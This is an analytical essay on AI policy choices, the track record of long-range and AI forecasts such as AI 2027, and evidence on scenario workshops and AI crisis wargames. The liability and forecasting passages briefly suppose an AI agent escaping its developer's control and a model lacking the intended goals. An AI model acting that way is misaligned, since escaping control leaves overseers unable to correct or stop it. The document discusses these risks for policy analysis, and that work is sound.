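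Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Sætra and Danaher note that liability both compensates victims and deters careless behaviour. But a company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it too little. Compulsory insurance might cover part of the difference. People who fear extinction can't rely on liability, because there would be nobody left to sue. Legislators also have to decide who should pay. This may be the employer if it chose biased hiring software, but is more likely to be the developer if an agent escapes.

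The case for laws against discrimination doesn't depend on any AI forecast. Longtermists have no reason to oppose these laws, but they have little reason to prioritize them unless the inequality caused by discrimination would last a very long time. The two sides therefore compete here only for legislative time and enforcement funding.

Limits on computing power divide them more deeply. A cap on the largest training runs wouldn't affect most hiring software, which needs far less computation. It might also reduce the risk of a sudden catastrophe while increasing the risk of one that builds up gradually, because it could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. Such concentration is one of the causes of collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Sarma and colleagues have a similar worry about premature regulation, which could burden start-ups, obstruct open models and discourage research without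 anyone noticing the loss. Competition law or public access to computing power could help reduce the concentration, but a government can't strictly cap training runs and also let everyone train the most powerful models.

The effects of a pause depend on what stops. If companies stop training larger models, the hiring and policing programs already in use keep running, and if employers stop using AI to choose staff, the race to build superintelligence continues. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. People on all sides could support a short pause like this to repair a known fault, but they would disagree about when to end it. Someone concerned about the security of tests would resume training once the company had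 isolated its agents properly, while someone who feared extinction would first want evidence that much more capable systems could be controlled. An agreement to pause that didn't state the reasons for it would probably last only until the companies asked to start again.

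## How reliable long-range forecasts have been

Limits on computing power and a pause in development are the two policies whose value depends most on when transformative AI arrives, so the case for them depends partly on long-range forecasts. Some long-range forecasts about politics and technology have now reached their target dates, as have some shorter-range forecasts about AI.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

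In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. People arguing for or against such forecasting usually cite a few old predictions that look brilliant or silly. He looked for large collections of forecasts instead, but found that he could learn very little from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks arguably met that deadline if wide access means thousands of users, but nothing did if it means billions. A 1972 forecast, by contrast, was specific enough to check. It predicted that carbon dioxide in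 the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370.

Few precise forecasts came with a probability, which makes it hard to judge the forecaster's calibration. A person whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she was 50 percent sure of each, but badly overconfident if she was 90 percent sure. A forecaster can also look accurate by predicting only what was nearly certain. To detect this, a scorer has to know how well a simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, would have done, and usually nobody has worked that out. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent forecasting exercises ever checked the results.

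None of this shows that long-range forecasting fails. It means that for most of its history neither side had good evidence.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Better evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Muehlhauser quotes as saying earlier that nobody had been shown to predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) returned to questions he had asked in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022.

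In both years, forecasters estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries would test at least one nuclear weapon and then declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. A well-informed person might know which countries are most likely to want a bomb, even though nobody can name the American president 25 years from now. Tetlock's earlier work had found that on faster-moving subjects, such as changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators, specialists struggled to beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies even within five years.

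The team scored each answer with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A tougher comparison is a rule that always answers with the observed frequency of such events, which no forecaster could have known beforehand.

The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), which the team reported in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators. The AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting.

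| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Score of the frequency rule | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts were almost as accurate at 25 years as at five. India, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to test nuclear weapons. The specialists had given them average chances of 71 to 75 percent, while the other forecasters had given them just over 50 percent. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts.

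The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that the difference exists because the causes of nuclear proliferation are more regular than those of border changes. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology, enough money and a government that wants one, so a specialist can work through something like a checklist. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people can know the politics of Sudan, Canada and Ukraine equally well.

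The study was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3 percent chance had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers. Three countries account for all the nuclear changes. The specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of building a bomb, and if it had done so and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' lead over the other forecasters would have shrunk. Tetlock and colleagues admit they asked fairly easy questions about a fairly calm period.

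Still, the results are evidence against sceptics' claim that forecasting this far ahead is impossible. In another of the commentaries, *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast (2023) welcomes the study because it tests forecasts systematically instead of picking out a famous success or failure.

How much of this applies to AI depends on what one wants to forecast. Training a large model takes chips, electricity and money, which specialists can track much as they track uranium enrichment. AI's effects on jobs, elections and wars have many local causes, as border changes do. No country has yet been through a transition to transformative AI, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from.

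### Predictions about AI

The oldest evidence on AI forecasts is discouraging. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

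Many predictors seem to have chosen dates close enough to interest people but far enough away that they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. That doesn't mean every such date is wrong. A 2005 prediction that AI was 25 years away has until 2030 to come true. The collection may also lean towards early dates, because people who expect AI in 200 years have little reason to publish a prediction.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including some AI experts, gave probabilities for more precise questions. They forecast events up to 2100, but a few questions on AI came due by 2025. For three of these, participants forecast the best score AI would achieve on a standard test by June 2025. The table shows the probability that each group's forecasts assigned to AI scoring at least as well as it did.

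| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | AI reached this score |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | AI reached this score |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | AI reached this score |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | AI reached it in July 2025 |

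All the figures in the first three rows are below 50 percent. If the forecasts of test scores had been well calibrated, such figures would have been above 50 percent about as often as below. The superforecasters, despite their record in geopolitics, did worse than the experts. On average, they gave the four outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, while the experts gave them 24.6 percent.

The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same few models did well on all the tests. The participants also expected more progress on climate technology than there was, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no relationship between people's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was.

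The institute's newer panel of experts may be making the same mistake, even though its members could already see how much the tournament's forecasts had underestimated progress. In its 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute concluded that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. In a separate survey of predictions for 2025, respondents expected AI to score 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best score was 81 percent. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, argues that forecasters as a group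 shouldn't change their views much in response to the overshoot.

Individuals who made bold claims about 2025 did worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which *2025 in AI predictions*, an outsider's review, marks as mostly false. The review also marks as false a forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A single failure at 60 percent proves little, since a well-calibrated forecaster should be wrong on four in ten such forecasts.

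### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is worth examining because it makes many dated predictions and its lead writer, Kokotajlo, had forecast well once before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, nearly everything in his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 came true. Among the exceptions, American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, two to three years earlier than he had expected. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote this favourable assessment, also helped write *AI 2027*.

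In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100 percent means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50 percent means that they moved half as fast. The team sorted 15 predictions into categories, averaged each category, and then averaged the categories. The result is between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the kind of average, and the team rounds it to about 65.

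Money is one of the categories. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the *AI 2027* scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, as the scenario had it. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Eli Lifland of the *AI 2027* team puts valuation at 44 percent of the scenario's pace and the two measures together at 80 percent. If the two count equally, revenue must have grown at about 116 percent of the scenario's pace.

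The plain average of all 15 predictions is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The team considers these figures less informative because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. When the AI Futures Project later re-evaluated the predictions, it found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed.

The scenario starts in April 2025, and AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70 to 90 percent, it would begin between spring and autumn 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Because the team expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on, it moved the dates later in its first grading, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

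Forecasters' grades for their own predictions need checking, even when they are as modest as 65 percent. One example involves METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The graph of it that the forecasters published in 2025 contained an error. On the version of the time horizon that requires success in 80 percent of attempts, progress was 66 percent as fast as in the published graph, but 104 percent as fast as in a central curve from the model that the graph was supposed to show. The corrected curve is more useful for predicting what comes next, but an outside judge would probably have held the forecasters to the graph they published.

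Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. It argued that the most important prediction concerned "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research, and that the team had found this growing at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of what uplift was in early 2025, so most of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point, not slow growth afterwards. The blogger accepted this and corrected the post. The mistaken starting point still matters, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that process has further to go if it started from a lower level.

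Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up programmers. METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, and the median respondent said AI had doubled their coding speed.

The team also judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on pace, though these are easier to grade generously. One long passage, on how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules, was already true when *AI 2027* came out, as the team admits. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the team now puts the real lead at two months at most. One reader asked how the team could grade that prediction without naming the leading company. Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can score a claim that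 a model has the right goals until something goes wrong. This is a problem because the story's two endings depend on whether the model has the right goals.

It also isn't clear whose forecast the grade measures. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Another comment by a member of the *AI 2027* team, on *My AI predictions for 2027*, places the story at roughly the 80th percentile of how fast the commenter expected AI to develop, which means the commenter gave slower progress about an 80 percent chance. Progress at 65 percent of the story's pace is about what the commenter should have expected, but it counts as a miss for Kokotajlo.

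The team published all its numerical predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so others can recalculate the results with different weights. Outsiders have graded a similar forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. Two others are unresolved, and two are too early to grade. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later.

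The next forecasts in *AI 2027* that can be tested are for the end of 2026. By then, the scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annual revenue and, according to the team's summary, a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In September, citing unnamed sources, Axios put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* that the company was seeking funding at a little over half the scenario's valuation.

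### From test scores to society, and from two years to thirty

The survey for 2025 overestimated a test score and underestimated AI companies' revenue. A planner who knew only about the first error might have wrongly concluded that the companies would also earn less than expected.

Test scores can mislead because of problems with the tests themselves. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, because the best systems approach the maximum score or have seen the questions in training. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems. At least 59.4 percent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.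 That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test, so even an excellent programmer might have struggled to score much above 84 percent.

People also disagree about what test scores imply. The Epoch AI analysis found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But Epoch AI also notes that someone who thinks the tests are a poor measure of human-level AI can expect rapid gains on them and still expect human-level AI late. The blogger at Second Thoughts estimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, which he called extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for systems as capable as their scores suggest. If he is right, a forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about AI's effect on jobs.

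Errors in a growth rate also compound over time, which makes longer forecasts less reliable. The LessWrong discussion of the *AI 2027* grades quotes Alexander's retrospective on Biological Anchors, Cotra's compute-based model. The model's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but it assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year. Alexander puts the true figure at 200 percent, and this error alone was enough to throw off the model's forecast date. Over five years, 30 percent growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200 percent growth multiplies it by 243, a difference of about 65 times.

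Small errors in a predicted growth rate are hard to notice early on. If a forecaster expects growth of 30 percent a year and the true rate is 40 percent, her estimate is only 14 percent too low after two years, and people would probably consider it a good forecast. After thirty years, the true figure is about nine times her estimate.

A short record can also miss the part of a forecast that people disagree about. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one of normal progress until early 2027 and one of sudden acceleration after that. Everything the team has graded belongs to the first story. The blogger thinks that people who expect an explosion of progress and people who expect gradual change make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland disagrees and expects those who look carefully to find evidence earlier. He may be right, but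 two years of good forecasts about ordinary progress provide little evidence about which group is right.

The nuclear specialists' forecasts show that accuracy doesn't have to fall much over 25 years. But researchers could learn this only by waiting 25 years, and the result was different for forecasts about borders. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and thirty-year forecasts are still decades from being resolved.

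### Rare disasters and the far future

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an 11 percent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18 percent. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than the others, with the same knowledge and reasoning. A forecaster's record on very rare, very large events depends heavily on whether they happen to occur.

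The specialists' better score doesn't help with longer periods either. They put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40 percent and the others put it at 42 percent, so it makes little difference which group one trusts. Those forecasts come due in 2097.

Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe would do little to settle whose forecasts were better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median probability of reaching the end of the century without one was 99.88 percent among the sceptics and 80 percent among the concerned group. That outcome would therefore favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to assess the forecasts.

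The far future, in Greaves and MacAskill's sense, begins about four times as far ahead as the longest forecasts that Tetlock's team has fully scored. Longtermists can reply that they need to estimate only the chance of a catastrophe fairly soon and roughly how long the effects of preventing it would last, not predict events in the year 5000. Forecasting records provide a little evidence about how reliable the first estimate is, since people who misjudge AI progress may misjudge its dangers too.

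They provide no evidence about the second, the yearly chance that a later event cancels the benefit. In the earlier example based on Tarsney's model, spending on AI safety beat public health only if that chance was below 1 percent. Suppose somebody tried to confirm this only by watching for such an event and seeing none. If the true chance were 1 percent a year, 100 years would still pass without one 37 percent of the time. Reducing that figure to 5 percent would take about 300 years without an event, and the observer would still have to assume that the danger stays the same in every later century.

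## Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

Researchers can test how a scenario exercise affects the people who take part by asking experts for a judgement, running the exercise and asking again. They can do this even though nobody can yet check a forecast about later centuries. It is much harder to find out whether the second judgement is better. It may take 30 years to learn whether a new port was a good investment, and by then many other things will have affected the result. Most experiments therefore measure only whether people change their minds.

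Even these experiments are rare. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used scenario planning. Yet *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the evidence of the method's effect on executives' judgement as "almost nonexistent".

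### Probabilities that add up to 158 percent

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, since someone who has imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. Tetlock tested this on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, he had them imagine different futures for the Japanese economy and different ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they must if exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158 percent.

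Each story was easy to picture. For example, Quebec might secede, and then the Maritime provinces might cling to Ontario while Alberta turned towards the United States. The experts gave each new story some probability without lowering the others by the same amount. The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

The effect was strongest among the open-minded specialists Tetlock calls foxes. They usually forecast better than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but the hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

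The same mistake could change a decision about AI. Suppose an official gives a take-off a 30 percent chance and slower progress 70 percent. In a workshop she considers four ways AI might take off and gives each 20 percent, but she leaves slower progress at 70, so her total is 150 percent. If she notices and divides every figure by 1.5, the chance of a take-off has still risen from 30 to 53 percent, although she has learned nothing about AI. In the earlier example of a government choosing between waiting, preparing in steps and restricting AI, preparing was best only up to a 47 percent chance of a take-off. She would now recommend restriction because the workshop divided one possibility into more parts than the other.

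Econlib gives no sample sizes, and two topics are a narrow basis for a general rule. Forecasters can also learn to watch for the problem. *Better forecasting* describes a later project in which less than an hour of training a year taught some forecasters to develop scenarios and that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. The British scenario team avoids the arithmetic by not asking for probabilities, but an official can still leave a workshop privately more confident that a take-off is coming.

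### Experts on ports and highways

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which faced real decisions about ports, roads and railways for the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts to advise them, including company owners, transport executives and government planners.

Each expert first filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The organisers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while giving every group a similar mix of professions. The experts read their scenario, discussed it in their group, divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed up to three as wasteful. After they answered the questionnaire again, all the groups met, saw each other's scenarios and results, and discussed which investments would be useful in most of the scenarios. They then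 answered the questionnaire a third time.

Two earlier experiments with students had produced opposite results on confidence. Business students became less sure after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. Psychology students became surer of their 50-year forecasts on matters such as the murder rate in Chicago. Among the transport experts, average confidence hardly changed. At one workshop, held at a port, it was 81.1 percent before the exercise and 81.4 percent after the experts had seen all the scenarios.

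Individual judgements did change a great deal. At the port, 70 percent of the answers had changed by the end of the day, in the recommendation, the confidence or both. At a state transport department, 55 percent had. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the scenarios, because people often answer the same question differently the second time. Small random changes were also more likely to show up at the port, where the questionnaire had seven levels of confidence instead of four. The workshops had no control group to show how many such changes to expect, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice.

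The effect of a single scenario is clearer. When an investment was useful in an expert's own scenario, 63 percent of the judgements that changed became more favourable to it, compared with 47 percent for all investments. When the investment was wasteful there, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. The advice an expert gave halfway through the day therefore depended partly on which scenario brochure the organisers happened to send. Some of this may reflect a wish to be consistent, since the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, and someone who has just voted for a rail line in front of colleagues will probably support it on paper. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent among all the experts.

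Anyone who reads only one detailed AI scenario risks favouring the policies that would work in that scenario. A civil servant who has read only *AI 2027*, for example, may prefer different policies from one who has read only a story about slow progress.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, gave scenario planners their best result. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, from paying for specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later how to spend it. The table shows how their choices changed after they saw several scenarios.

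| Way of investing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Money for the whole category (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Scenario planners hope for this move towards flexibility, since a flexible plan can cope with more futures. The evidence for it is weaker than 351 independent answers would provide, because each expert gave 13 of them and one person's answers tend to be correlated. Half of the choices were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such bad condition that it needed specific projects immediately, whatever the future held.

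The flexible choice is not always better, since a government that keeps its options open on AI may end up paying for several half-finished programmes. The experts were not held accountable for their advice, and nobody checked whether they still held their new opinions a month later. A firm like Shell, which uses scenarios continually, might see larger or different effects.

### Correcting known mistakes

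Another way to judge an exercise is to test whether it reduces a known psychological bias, such as framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, many people will accept a policy described as saving 90 percent of jobs but reject the same policy described as destroying 10 percent of them. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

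The result on framing is encouraging because an experimenter can measure consistency. The result on quality is weaker because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have spent time on an elaborate exercise may well think they decided better. The findings also may not apply to government officials, who, unlike management students, have to defend a ministry's budget or explain a change of policy to the press.

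Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closer to measuring success. Their players ran an imaginary business over several rounds of a computer simulation and could succeed only by giving up their old strategy. Scenario analysis helped them do this indirectly, by strengthening their belief in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well the player had been doing before.

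This simulation was designed so that changing strategy was the right answer. If the old strategy had still been best, the same encouragement might have done harm. A government with a sensible AI policy could abandon it after a vivid workshop, and an experiment in which everyone needs to change can't show how often this would happen.

Evidence from real organisations is mostly anecdotal. Shell coped with the 1973 oil embargo better than many rivals, but nobody knows how it would have done without its scenarios. One study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for such exercises. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls the usual success stories extremely weak as scientific evidence and recommends studying failures, which are more likely to show when the method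 doesn't work.

### The appeal of a detailed story

Another problem with detailed stories like *AI 2027* is that every extra step makes them less likely. In the earlier example of a ten-step story where each step has an 80 percent chance, the first three steps have a 51 percent chance of all happening, and all ten have only about an 11 percent chance. Even at 95 percent a step, the whole story would have only a 60 percent chance.

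If the writer adds an eleventh step, also with an 80 percent chance, to explain why the company in the story takes such a risk, the probability of the whole story falls below 9 percent. But many readers will find the story more convincing, because they now have a reason for what the company does.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect on professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher estimate, though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

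Good writing can make people trust a scenario more than they should. *Anticipating Impacts* asked people writing scenarios about AI and the news to be creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a £2 bonus for the best tenth. It also cites earlier work on what makes audiences trust a scenario, such as a plausible plot and compelling characters. But compelling characters don't make the events more likely, and each added detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely.

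The 11 percent figure is the chance of this particular story, not of its ending. If AI could bring about the same ending in three other ways, each with a 5 percent chance, and only one of the four could happen, the ending would have a chance of about 26 percent. Dismissing a danger because one account of it is improbable is therefore also a mistake.

Scenario writers reasonably reply to this objection that a story can test a plan without being probable. A school's fire drill might assume that a fire starts in the kitchen at ten o'clock. That exact fire will almost certainly never happen, but the drill can still reveal a locked exit. Similarly, while writing a story, the AI Futures Project found that its proposed pause depended on inspection technology that didn't exist. That gap would matter in any future where two rivals wanted to check each other's promises, even if most of the story never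 happened.

The importance of a flaw in a plan depends on the probability of the steps that make the plan fail. If a plan fails whenever the first three steps in the ten-step story occur, those steps have a 51 percent chance of occurring, even though the full story has only an 11 percent chance. A planner who finds a flaw should therefore remove as many details from the story as possible and see whether the plan still fails. If it fails only when all ten steps occur, fixing the flaw is probably less urgent.

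### Games about AI crises

*AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and RAND has run many games about AGI in a series called *Infinite Potential*. The RAND games use its "Day After" method, in which players face a plausible crisis, consider its implications and work out a response. The series report on economic and social crises covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. A game usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts and think-tank researchers.

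Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could remove whole categories of jobs faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried that if AI produced more while fewer people worked, governments would collect less income tax just as more people needed help. Another repeated concern was that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist regulation. Players found no easy answer to competition with China, because slowing AI adoption to avoid unrest at home could mean losing ground abroad.

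RAND's recommendations resemble the triggers that scenario planners favour. Governments would monitor jobs in real time and approve emergency spending in advance, which would start automatically once job losses passed a set level. They would also learn to evaluate advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on companies' reports, and test shorter working weeks or a basic income before a crisis.

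A second RAND report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, with five scenarios that include a cyberattack and an energy dispute on the Korean peninsula. A third RAND report covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. The periods overlap, and one scenario appears in both of the first two reports, so some games may be counted twice and the combined total of 69 could be too high.

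Intelligence Rising, a longer game, is about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others are doing. It can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice usually helps determine whether the system is safe.

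Across the games, companies nearly always raced each other when their research was public, and governments usually backed the companies from their own country. Teams used their cyber power to steal research, and in quite a few games the team in second place attacked the leader near the end. Governments tended to be dealing with problems from the last generation of AI while companies were already building the next one. When the American and Chinese teams negotiated at the last minute, they usually failed to agree on terms. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and agreed on a treaty with strict inspection.

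Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, usually at least one party broke it. Agreements can be broken this often even when most parties comply. If four parties each have a 25 percent chance of cheating, and they decide independently, at least one will cheat 68 percent of the time, although on average three of the four will comply. Whether the agreement survives then depends on how much damage one cheater can do, which inspection and computing power mostly determine.

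### Evidence about players

A game's results depend heavily on its rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments in the game usually fell behind. Each Infinite Potential game also starts with AGI advancing faster than governments can manage it. When players conclude that existing tools are too slow, they are partly repeating that premise.

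Playing more games doesn't remove this difficulty. Observers can learn a lot about how players behave under a game's conditions, but very little about what will happen in the real world. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising used nearly the same rules, and the three people who ran them had helped design the game and later wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 games. They acknowledge these limitations and warn that their views may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

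The choice of players also matters. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about risks from AI. At least 39 included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which made the moves more realistic. But 21 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and no in-person games took place in China. The moves made by teams playing China are therefore mainly evidence of how people in Western AI circles expect China to behave.

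Games are better evidence about institutions. If a dozen former officials can't say which agency has the power to respond to a crisis, or which fund would pay for the response, a government has learned something useful even if that crisis never comes. Players in Intelligence Rising who represented governments struggled to think of new kinds of regulation, which suggests that experts should prepare some options in advance. Governments can check other concerns without a game. A finance ministry, for example, can look up how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages and work out what would happen if employment fell by a tenth.

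Whether games also improve players' later decisions is a separate question. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game taught people how complex and uncertain AI policy is, and they planned to study its effect on participants separately. A facilitator's impression is weak evidence, because players who enjoyed themselves will often say they learned a lot. A stronger test would randomly assign some officials to a game and others to an equally long briefing, then give both groups an unfamiliar AI problem six months later. Independent judges who didn't know who had played could compare their answers.

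### From using scenarios to making better policy

A government can use scenarios without making better decisions. A minister might mention *AI 2027* in a speech, but the story may not affect anything she does. If a department tests its skills policy against the five British scenarios and changes the policy as a result, the exercise has affected a decision. To show that the change was an improvement, an evaluator would still have to compare the department's results with those of similar departments that didn't use the scenarios, or at least check whether the weakness that prompted the change turned out to be real.

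Studies of national AI strategies mostly deal with the earlier stages. By 2025 more than 60 countries had published one. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines how well the goals, foresight methods and policy measures fit together in a sample described only as "15-20" strategies, so any percentage based on it would be a rough guide to what governments generally do. A strategy can also mention a scenario workshop whose results nobody used.

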